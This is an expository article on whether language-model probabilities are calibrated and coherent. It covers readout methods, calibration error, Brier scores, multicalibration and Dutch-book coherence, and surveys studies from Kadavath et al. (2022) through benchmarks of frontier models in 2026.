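# Calibration and Coherence of Language Model Probabilities

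## What a language model's probability is and how it can be tested

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. People now ask chatbots, which run on these models, how likely it is that a claim is true, that a patient needs urgent care, or that a share price will fall. Automated pipelines also use these models, and may flag a claim or pass a case to a human when a model's probability crosses a threshold.

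Researchers can test whether these numbers should be treated as probabilities. They mostly use calibration tests, which compare the numbers with what turns out to be true. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives 70% are true. Coherence tests check whether the model's answers to related questions could all come from one probability distribution.

### Probabilities of text

The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Multiplying such numbers gives the probability of a whole string. For tokens $w_1$ to $w_T$, the chain rule of probability says

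$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", and then 0.5 to the marker that ends the text. The one-word completion "Canberra" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The other 0.3 of the original 0.6 goes to longer completions that start with "Canberra", which is why the formal definition in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) has a separate factor for the end of the string.

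A language model defines a valid probability distribution over strings by construction, unless it gives some probability to strings that never end, which common models do not. Training changes the probabilities but not whether they are valid. The distribution describes which text comes next, and *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) collects cases where this differs from the probability that something is true. Language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow one. About a tenth of a population may say that the Earth is flat, and a model probability that matches this share reflects how common the opinion is rather than the probability that the Earth is flat.

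Their central example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates written reports of coin tosses may produce "heads" more often than that, because writers do. A model trained to guess correctly should answer "heads" every time, so its probability for the word approaches 1. A model's probability for "heads" can therefore differ from 0.6 even when the model is working as trained.

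Wording causes a further gap because the same fact can be phrased in many ways. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) imagines a patient record to which a model might respond "urgent review" or "immediate escalation", which both describe the same state. One prompt gives these phrases probabilities of .45 and .15. A reworded prompt with the same information gives them .20 and .40, which changes the more likely phrase but leaves the total at .60. That total is still only the probability of urgent language. In Dixon's example, a further statistical step, fitted on other cases, converts it into a probability of .51 that the patient is actually in the urgent state.

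The guarantee of validity also applies only within a single prompt. The model computes separate distributions over replies to "Is the claim supported?" and "Is the claim not supported?", and the probabilities in each distribution sum to one. The chain rule does not constrain how the probability of "yes" after one question relates to the probability of "yes" after the other.

### Three readouts

A language model assigns probabilities to text, so researchers need a method, called a readout, to obtain its probability for a claim. They commonly use three. The examples here use the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and all their figures are invented.

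**First-token probability.** The researcher asks "Is it true that the capital of Australia is Canberra? Answer yes or no" and reads the model's probability distribution over the first token of its answer. Suppose "yes" and "Yes" together have 0.82, "no" and "No" together have 0.08, and other tokens have the remaining 0.10. Rescaling over the two allowed answers gives "yes" a probability of 0.82 / 0.90, or about 0.91. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, use this method on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights. They also record the total before rescaling (0.90 in this example), because a low total means that the model was likely to write something other than yes or no. The method suits questions that list short options. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had their models choose among lettered options because otherwise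 the probability of an answer is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They also introduced a variant, P(True), in which the researcher shows the model a proposed answer and reads the probability of the token for "True".

**Verbalized probability.** The researcher asks the model for a probability, and the model writes a number such as "0.95". This works even when a model's token probabilities are hidden from users. Wagner and Abend favour this readout in principle because the number is at least meant to describe the event, though they grant that current models often do it badly. The number is ordinary generated text, so a model can write 0.95 for "yes" and 0.20 for "no" in the same reply, and researchers then have to rescale the pair. The numbers also tend to be coarse. Of the 960 verbalized answers that Li and colleagues collected from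 Qwen3.8-27B, 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05.

**Sampled-frequency confidence** is the share of a model's randomly sampled replies that give the same answer. For example, a researcher asks "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, letting the model pick its tokens at random according to their probabilities. If seven replies mean Canberra, whether they read "Canberra" or "It's Canberra", and three mean Sydney, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group the replies by using another language model to reduce each one to a short standard answer. This avoids the problem of many phrasings, because the share estimates the total probability of all strings with one meaning. The share still measures what the model tends to write. Treating it as the model's degree of belief requires assuming that the variation between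 random replies matches the model's uncertainty about the world, an assumption that Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call sampling faithfulness in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

So one model and one claim have yielded 0.91, 0.95 and 0.70, and none of these is more the model's "real" probability than the others. Even with a single readout, the result can depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and computed a score from the probabilities of its tokens, changing only the text that came before. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A calibration result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, readout and prompt.

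Typed-decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev, skip the readout. They take a declared yes/no or multiple-choice question and return probabilities instead of text. As with other models' probabilities, only testing can establish what these mean.

### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

Probabilities are calibrated if, among the claims that receive probability *p*, a fraction *p* are true. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026), about 60 of 100 events with a forecast of 0.6 should occur. The forecast does not indicate which ones.

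The table below gives the probabilities that three imaginary models assign to the same ten claims, six of which are true.

| Claim | True? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
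| 8 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Model A is calibrated on these claims. It gave 0.8 to five of them and four are true; it gave 0.4 to the other five and two are true. To reduce this comparison to one number, researchers sort the *N* forecasts into *M* bins of similar size and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

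where $|B_m|$ is the number of forecasts in bin *m*, conf is their average and acc is the share of the claims in the bin that are true. If each distinct forecast in the table gets its own bin, Model A has an error of zero. Model C has an error of 0.4, since everything it rated 0.6 is true and everything it rated 0.4 is false.

Model B also scores a perfect zero. It gives every claim 0.6, the overall share of true claims, so all ten forecasts land in one bin where the average forecast and the share of true claims are both 0.6. Matta and colleagues prove that a model that always states its own overall accuracy will score zero on any set of questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always says 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Because such a model gives every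 answer the same probability, its probabilities don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Model B lacks discrimination, the ability to separate true claims from false ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Model B ties on all of them and gets 0.5, no better than chance. Model A ranks 12 pairs correctly and ties on 10, for 17/24 or about 0.71. Model C ranks every pair correctly and gets 1, even though its calibration is the worst of the three. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show that Model C is severely underconfident.

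The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and Model A scores 0.20, Model B 0.24 and Model C 0.16. The Brier score is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their actual probability. If that probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which simplifies to $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$ and is smallest at *p* = *q*. Model C scores best on these ten claims because its ability to tell true from false outweighs its underconfidence. Its fault is also easier to correct than Model B's, since anyone who had seen enough of its record could read its 0.6 as "almost certainly true", while relabelling Model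 B's probabilities would add no information about which claims are true.

Calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts, while Matta and colleagues use twenty bins of equal width and take the square root of the average squared gap. Values calculated with different methods are not comparable, and bins with few forecasts make any of them noisy.

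### Coherence

Some errors in a forecast can also be found without knowing the outcome. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that, for the same case, assigns a probability of 0.7 to "the claim is supported" and 0.6 to "the claim is ...". Exactly one of these statements is true, so their probabilities must sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3. A program that accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5 will accept both. If the program checks only one of them, its decision depends on whether the programmer worded the statement with a "not". A bettor could also make a guaranteed profit from the two probabilities, using a set of bets known as a Dutch book. A calibration test that used only the positively worded statements would miss the inconsistency.

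The rule that this pair breaks follows from the axioms of probability: no probability is negative; a statement that must be true has probability one; and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. A set of probabilities is coherent if some distribution that obeys these axioms yields all of them. Researchers test coherence on a bundle, the set of answers a model gives to several logically related questions about one case. They mostly check four consequences of the axioms.

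- **Complements sum to one:** P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1. One of the two must be true and they cannot both be.
- **Exhaustive, exclusive options sum to one.** If a passage must support, contradict or leave open a claim, then the probabilities of the three add up to one, including when the model answers a separate yes/no question about each.
- **A claim is no more probable than what it entails.** A team that won the final also reached it, so P(won) cannot exceed P(reached). The difference is the probability of reaching the final and losing.
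- **The law of total probability:** P(*A*) = P(*A* given *B*) P(*B*) + P(*A* given not *B*) P(not *B*). Suppose a model gives 0.4 to an infection's being bacterial, 0.9 to recovery within a week if it is and 0.5 if it is not. Recovery then has to get 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66. An answer of 0.8 to the direct question is incoherent with the rest.

Each check is valid only if the questions are related as stated. The probabilities of three labels need not sum to one if the labels overlap or leave out a possibility. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the definitions in every question, along with a statement that exactly one label applies.

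A model that gives 1/3 to each of three labels, and 2/3 to the negation of each, passes every coherence check that Li and colleagues run. Like a constant forecast, these probabilities give no information about the particular case, and they would be just as coherent if the evidence overwhelmingly favored one label.

A calibration test needs many cases, each with a probability and a verdict on whether the claim was true. A single claim at 0.7 is compatible with either outcome, and even if 100 claims each have a 70% chance of being true, the number that turn out true will commonly differ from 70 by four or five. A coherence test needs several related questions about each case but no verdict. One case can be enough to expose a violation, as with 0.7 and 0.6, but measuring how often a model's probabilities are incoherent takes more cases. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language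 Models*, point out that researchers can therefore test the coherence of forecasts about events that have not happened yet, when nobody could know whether the forecasts are calibrated.

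## The view that matching frequencies makes a score a probability

Most researchers who test language models' probabilities rely on calibration. This practice reflects the view that a score between 0 and 1 is a probability if it matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a version of this view that studies of language models still cite, which is that a calibrated confidence score "represents a true probability".

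### The case for the view

A neural network's raw score has no meaning outside that network unless it is calibrated. Someone who sees a calibrated 0.8 can expect about 80% of such claims to be true, without a theory of what happens inside the model. The same test works for every readout. Researchers can measure the first-token probability, the verbalized number and the share of samples, then keep whichever matches the frequencies best, without settling which one the model "really" believes.

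Calibration is enough for many practical decisions. Suppose a hospital accepts a model's answers when they score at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a doctor. If the scores are calibrated and the accepted ones average 0.95, the hospital can expect about 50 errors in every 1,000 accepted answers. Guo and colleagues give a similar example, in which an automated diagnosis system passes cases to human doctors when the network's confidence is low. The error estimate needs only one answer per patient, so it would hold even if the model's answer to the negated question were inconsistent with the first, as long as the hospital never asked that question.

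Calibration also ties the numbers to facts, which coherence does not. A model can give perfectly coherent probabilities and be wrong about almost everything.

The last argument is that training pushes a model's probabilities towards the observed frequencies. Language models first learn from large amounts of text by minimizing log loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Log loss is a proper score, like the Brier score, and its expected value reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities. For example, suppose a model gives 0.7 to claims that are true 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. If it gave them 0.6 instead, the loss would be about 0.673.

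This argument applies most directly to first-token probabilities, because the loss is computed on the next token of a text. With some extra steps, it also applies to the share of sampled answers. The loss does not reward accurate verbalized probabilities in the same way. When a training text contains "I'm 70% sure", the model lowers its loss by predicting the "70" that the writer chose, whether or not that writer was well calibrated. If verbalized probabilities are calibrated, that needs another explanation.

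### From image classifiers to chatbots

A network trained on log loss can also be badly calibrated. Guo and colleagues tested image and document classifiers, and found that a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, compared with 4.85% for an older five-layer design. Their explanation is that a large network eventually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, after which it can lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. In one training run, log loss on new images rose while the share misclassified fell from 29% to 27%.

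Temperature scaling is a simple repair. The researcher divides all the raw scores by one number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the network still chooses the same answers. The researcher picks the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of labelled examples. This reduced the large network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. The method assumes that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the cases people will use the network on.

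In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied these questions in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, including questions from BIG-Bench (a broad collection of tasks), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. The largest model was also well calibrated when it judged whether a proposed answer was true, except that it was overconfident near 0 and 1.

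These results depended on the form of the question. When the researchers replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much worse. The model gave the new option too little probability, and twenty worked examples in the prompt did not fix this.

They also depended on the subject matter. The same team trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and trained an extra output to predict the share that were correct. Models trained on trivia questions gave estimates that were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On LAMBADA, where the task is to complete a passage of a story, their estimates were far too low nearly everywhere. Their Brier score there was 0.431, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 0.5. Adding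 story completion, arithmetic and programming to the training questions improved the score to 0.108.

Developers usually train a chatbot further after it has learned from text. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to produce replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that it made their models' probabilities look very poorly calibrated, because it concentrates probability on the replies that earn the most reward. A single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three test sets. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.71 and one of 0.99 to 0.86.

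The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) described the same pattern in a much stronger model. On a subset of MMLU, OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answers A to D with how often those answers were correct. The model was highly calibrated before post-training and significantly worse afterwards. The comparison used only one set of questions in one format, but it became the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration.

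Later in 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked whether another readout could recover what post-training had damaged. They tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The companies did not reveal most of these models' token probabilities, so the researchers compared verbalized probabilities with sampled-frequency confidence, based on ten answers to each question. They also tried asking for four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the most probable guess. GPT-4 had these calibration errors:

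| Question set | Share of ten samples | Verbalized, one guess | Verbalized, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

The verbalized numbers were better calibrated on all three sets. This was common among the other models, but with a single guess, both Claude models tested did worse on the science questions when they verbalized. Small changes to the request also mattered. ChatGPT's error on trivia was 0.068 when it gave its answer and probability in one reply, but 0.131 when it answered first and gave the probability in a second turn.

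The differences between the rows are larger than most of the differences between the columns. GPT-4's verbalized probabilities look very well calibrated on trivia and poorly calibrated on questions written to trip up language models. Its calibration error therefore depends on the questions, even when the readout and the prompt are fixed.

### Why base models are calibrated on meaning

A base model is a model trained only on text, with no post-training. Log loss rewards it for assigning good probabilities to tokens, but an answer such as "Paris" can be phrased in many ways, and the loss has no term for their total probability. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why this total is often calibrated anyway.

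Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's replies share one meaning, that meaning is correct only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer until they total 60% would reduce the model's loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, plausibly but without proof, that training will already have made any easy improvements of this kind.

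A language model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely it has to change its probabilities from the first token on. It can do this only if the likely meaning of its answer is predictable before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is then easy, requiring only a small addition to the network, but they do not prove that training will produce it.

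They tested the explanation in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They measured sampled-frequency confidence from 50 replies to each question and compared it with how often the most common answer was correct. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single phrase or a full sentence. Small models were less accurate than large ones but about as well calibrated.

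Post-trained models were often overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps to separate possible causes. The first was the base model, and the second had trained further on example conversations, still with log loss. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the replies that people preferred and does not use a proper score. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two did better. So training a model to hold conversations need not ruin its calibration. In this case the damage came with the change of objective, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

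Step-by-step reasoning also disturbed calibration, making base models underconfident on mathematics problems. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the correct answer and the other 20 make various errors, the model's confidence is 0.6, but across many such problems the most common answer is almost always right. The theory predicts this miscalibration, because a model that needs to work through a problem cannot anticipate its answer at the first token. To test this on grade-school mathematics, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The accuracy of these predictions can be measured without knowing the correct answers to the problems. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

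The result is the best support so far for the claim that training on log loss makes a model's probabilities meaningful. It applies when the questions resemble the training text and the answers in that text are mostly correct.

### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Companies now give most users access only to post-trained models, and often hide the token probabilities. Recent tests of the strongest models therefore rely mainly on numerical probabilities that the models write out.

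ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions required high-precision mathematics, a quarter spatial reasoning, and a quarter the recall of a specific word from a well-known text. The remaining quarter were "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose an option and wrote a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that its choice was correct, and went through all the questions three times. A human volunteer also answered them, with internet access and one minute per question.

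The table shows some of the results. The last column, computed here from the accuracies, gives the Brier score each would get by always stating its overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
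| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

The best models were about as well calibrated as the volunteer, and their probabilities were much more informative than an average repeated for every question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, would have scored better by giving the same probability every time. Five of the 15 models had Brier scores above 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. More reasoning improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but the score rose slightly to 0.121 at the high setting.

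On the unknowable questions, models often wrote 25%, the sensible number for a blind guess among four options. They were right more often than that, so they counted as underconfident, even though their caution was reasonable given what they could know. Whether such caution counts as an error depends on how guessable the questions happened to be.

Forecasting questions avoid the risk that a model has memorized the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes/no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which closed after October 1, 2025, the latest date covered by any tested model's training data. Each model gave an answer and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". Calibration errors ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Nel concluded that all five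 models were overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

The published figures suggest that much of this gap comes from the prompt. A model that gives "no" a 90% probability should write 10. If it instead writes 90, as the probability that its answer is right, the scoring treats this as a 90% forecast of "yes". Nel's accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines false "yes" answers with missed ones) give a rough count of how many times each model answered "no", which can be compared with how many times it wrote a figure below 50.

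| Model | Calibration error reported | "No" answers (approximate) | Numbers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 190 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 200 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 225 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 210 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 (highest reasoning) | 0.395 | 230 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" about 230 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It almost certainly always stated its confidence in its own answer, and three of the other models seem to have done so some of the time. Only Claude Opus 4.5 gave numbers that mostly fit the request, and it had by far the lowest error. The study therefore gives little reason to think that reasoning harms calibration. The results do still suggest overconfidence, because GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 80% while its answers were right 65% of the time, and 14 of the 20 events to which Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability above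 90% happened.

Open research problems are a harder test, because nobody knows the answers when the model gives its probability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They asked it to choose conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, by its own estimate, and then assign each a probability of success. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 would be chance, so they were useful for distinguishing the conjectures it resolved from those it didn't. The result covers only conjectures that the model chose and rated at 50% or more, so it may not carry over to problems chosen by someone else.

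### Probabilities that the question implies

In most calibration tests, each case has an outcome but no known correct probability, so researchers have to pool many cases. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using questions that contain the odds. In one, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completes the sentence with the marble's colour. The correct probability for red is 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

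They tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 165,000 marble problems with varying numbers and colours, and on smaller sets of word problems and random draws from a range of numbers. They measured the distance between the models' token probabilities and the probabilities implied by the problems, with zero as a perfect match. On the marble problems, GPT-4o scored 0.40 and the best model, GPT-3.5, scored 0.30. A fixed rule that gives 70% to whichever colour has more marbles scored 0.15, better than every model. On the word problems, all the models did worse than a rule that puts 100% on the larger number.

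The errors depended on the wording. GPT-4o mini often favoured the colour that came first in the sentence, regardless of the numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second. Naming white first instead of second could also change which rule GPT-4o mini's answers followed. Post-training increased the total probability on the permitted answers but concentrated it on one of them. Entropy measures how spread out probabilities are, and in the marble problems it was on average 0.5 bits lower for the chat models than for the base models.

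One possible explanation is that the models were picking the likelier colour rather than estimating its chance, as in Wagner and Abend's example of the biased coin. This explains the result only partly at best, because the researchers had instructed the chat models to match the numbers, and it does not explain why the order of the colours mattered. These models can often compute 99/197 when asked, so the finding applies to token probabilities in a continued sentence, not to everything a model can work out about a bag of marbles.

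### What the tests hold fixed

Except for the marble problems, these studies share a basic design. The researchers choose a set of questions, a wording and a readout, then obtain one score for each question and pool the scores. Each choice limits what they can conclude from the resulting error.

Some studies vary the wording. Kadavath and colleagues compared lettered options with true/false judgements, and Tian and colleagues tried about a dozen ways of asking ChatGPT, but both groups calculated a separate calibration error for each version. A model can give quite different numbers for the same question under two versions and still have a low error on both, because each error only compares one version's numbers with the outcomes. The three runs in Confidence Bench repeated the same wording, so they measure random variation and not the effect of rephrasing.

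Most of the questions are also unrelated to one another. Nel kept at most two questions from any series of related markets, since near-duplicates would add little independent evidence about calibration. This also removed most of the cases in which one forecast could contradict another. Kadavath and colleagues did include related claims in their true/false test, where they asked about the correct answer and one wrong answer to every question. At most one of the two can be right, so their probabilities should not sum to more than 1. A calibration curve pools all the claims, so it cannot show whether the probabilities in each pair meet this constraint.

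In many tests, a model gives the probability that its own answer is correct. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, a model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then this probability. Two models that answer the same question differently are therefore estimating the chances of different claims. A model may give no probability for the options it rejects.

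Finally, the researchers decide what fraction of the claims are true, and good calibration on one mixture of claims doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Kadavath and colleagues paired each correct answer with one incorrect answer, so exactly half of their true/false claims were true. If they had used every incorrect option of a four-option question, only a quarter would have been true, and the same scores could have been too high.

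### Errors that cancel, and calibration within groups

The mix of questions matters most when a model makes opposite errors on different kinds of question. Suppose a model assigns a score of 0.7 to each of 100 claims about history and 100 claims about medicine.

| Claims | Number | Model's probability | True | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 100 | 0.70 | 85 | 0.15 too low |
| Medicine | 100 | 0.70 | 55 | 0.15 too high |
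| Both together | 200 | 0.70 | 140 | 0 |

The pooled calibration error is zero, although the model is off by 15 points in both groups. If a clinic uses the model on claims that are 80% medical, only 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 61% of the claims scored 0.7 will be true. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it gives both groups the same new score.

Real models err in opposite directions on different kinds of question. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on competition-level problems. In Confidence Bench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and word recall but slightly underconfident about unknowable facts. In pooled figures, such errors offset each other to the extent that they fall into the same bins.

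Defenders of calibration have a good reply, which is to demand calibration within many groups at once. This stronger condition is called multicalibration. A researcher lists groups of cases, which may overlap, such as medical claims, claims in Spanish and claims about recent events. For every group *g* on the list and every probability *v* that the model gives, the share of true claims must be close to *v*:

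$$\bigl|\Pr(\text{true}\mid p=v,\ \text{case in } g)-v\bigr|\le\alpha,$$

where α is the largest error that the researcher will tolerate. In practice the condition ignores combinations of *g* and *v* that contain too few cases to judge.

A simple procedure moves a model's scores towards this condition. The researcher finds a group and a score where the error is too large, changes the score for those cases to the observed frequency, and repeats. In the example, history claims move from 0.70 to 0.85 and medical claims from 0.70 to 0.55. The average Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.1875, a drop of 0.0225, or 0.15 squared. Each correction lowers the average Brier score by the squared error times the share of cases affected. Since the Brier score cannot go below zero, the process ends after a limited number of large corrections.

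Multicalibration answers the objection about cancelling errors for every group on the list. It also fits the argument from training, because a model that misses a difference between two large groups could lower its loss by accounting for it. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument requires that no easy adjustment would lower the loss on any question set taken separately. Their finding that base models were calibrated on four different sets is weak evidence of multicalibration across four very broad groups.

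The condition requires far more data than current benchmarks have. Twenty groups with ten bins each make 200 combinations, so with 100 claims per combination a researcher would need 20,000 verdicts, or somewhat fewer if the groups overlap. Confidence Bench has 50 questions in each category, and some of Nel's categories have four or fewer.

Scores can still be wrong for groups that nobody listed. The medical claims that now get 0.55 might consist of 50 claims about anatomy, of which 40 are true, and 50 about drug doses, of which 15 are true. Adding these two groups to the list would reveal the errors but would require even more verdicts.

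Multicalibration also does little to test how a model's answers relate to each other. Within each group, it compares the model's probabilities for "the claim is supported" with the share of claims that are supported, and it can do the same for "the claim is not supported". It does not compare the two probabilities the model gives for a single claim unless the researcher asks both questions about that claim and uses the answer to one to define groups when testing the other.

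## The view that scores must also agree with one another

Because calibration tests rarely compare a model's answers to related questions, some researchers treat coherence as a separate requirement. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that coherence tests complement calibration tests, since a model can be well calibrated on many events and still incoherent, or coherent and poorly calibrated. Two theorems support the requirement, one about bets and one about forecasting scores, as do the problems that arise when a system acts on several inconsistent answers at once.

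### Bets that cannot lose

Suppose a model must trade with anyone at its stated probabilities. A ticket on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a model that gives the claim 0.7 must buy or sell that ticket for 0.70. The earlier model gave 0.7 to "the claim is supported" and 0.6 to "the claim is ...", so a bettor can sell it one ticket on each statement and collect 1.30. Exactly one ticket pays out, which costs the bettor 1 and leaves a profit of 0.30 whichever statement is true. If the two probabilities had summed to 0.8, the bettor could have bought both tickets for 0.80 and collected 1.

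The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a finite set of stated probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against it.

One half of the proof shows that if the probabilities all come from one distribution, no combination of bets can win in every outcome. Under that distribution, the average payout of every ticket equals its price, so every bet has an expected profit of zero, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive expected profit.

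The other half is geometric. Each possible outcome can be written as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each true statement. The two statements above allow only the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the possible lists. Here they form the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the two numbers sum to one. The forecast (0.7, 0.6) lies off that segment. If a forecast lies outside the set of weighted averages, a flat boundary can separate it from the set, and the coefficients in the boundary's equation give the stakes of a Dutch book. In this example, a line such as *x* + *y* = 1.15 separates them, and its coefficients are equal, so the winning bettor's stakes are equal too.

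A search over all possible bets therefore tests a set of answers against everything the axioms imply, and can find violations that a list of standard checks would miss. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, give an example for weather forecasts: P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) cannot exceed 1. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to warm, 0.7 to rainy and 0.4 to both. No two of these answers conflict, and they include no negation or complete set of options whose probabilities should sum to 1. But together they imply a probability of 1.1 for "warm or rainy". If each ticket pays 1 when its event happens and is priced at the model's probability, a bettor who sells the "warm" and "rainy" tickets and buys the "warm and rainy" ticket takes in a net 1.10 and pays out a net of at most 1.

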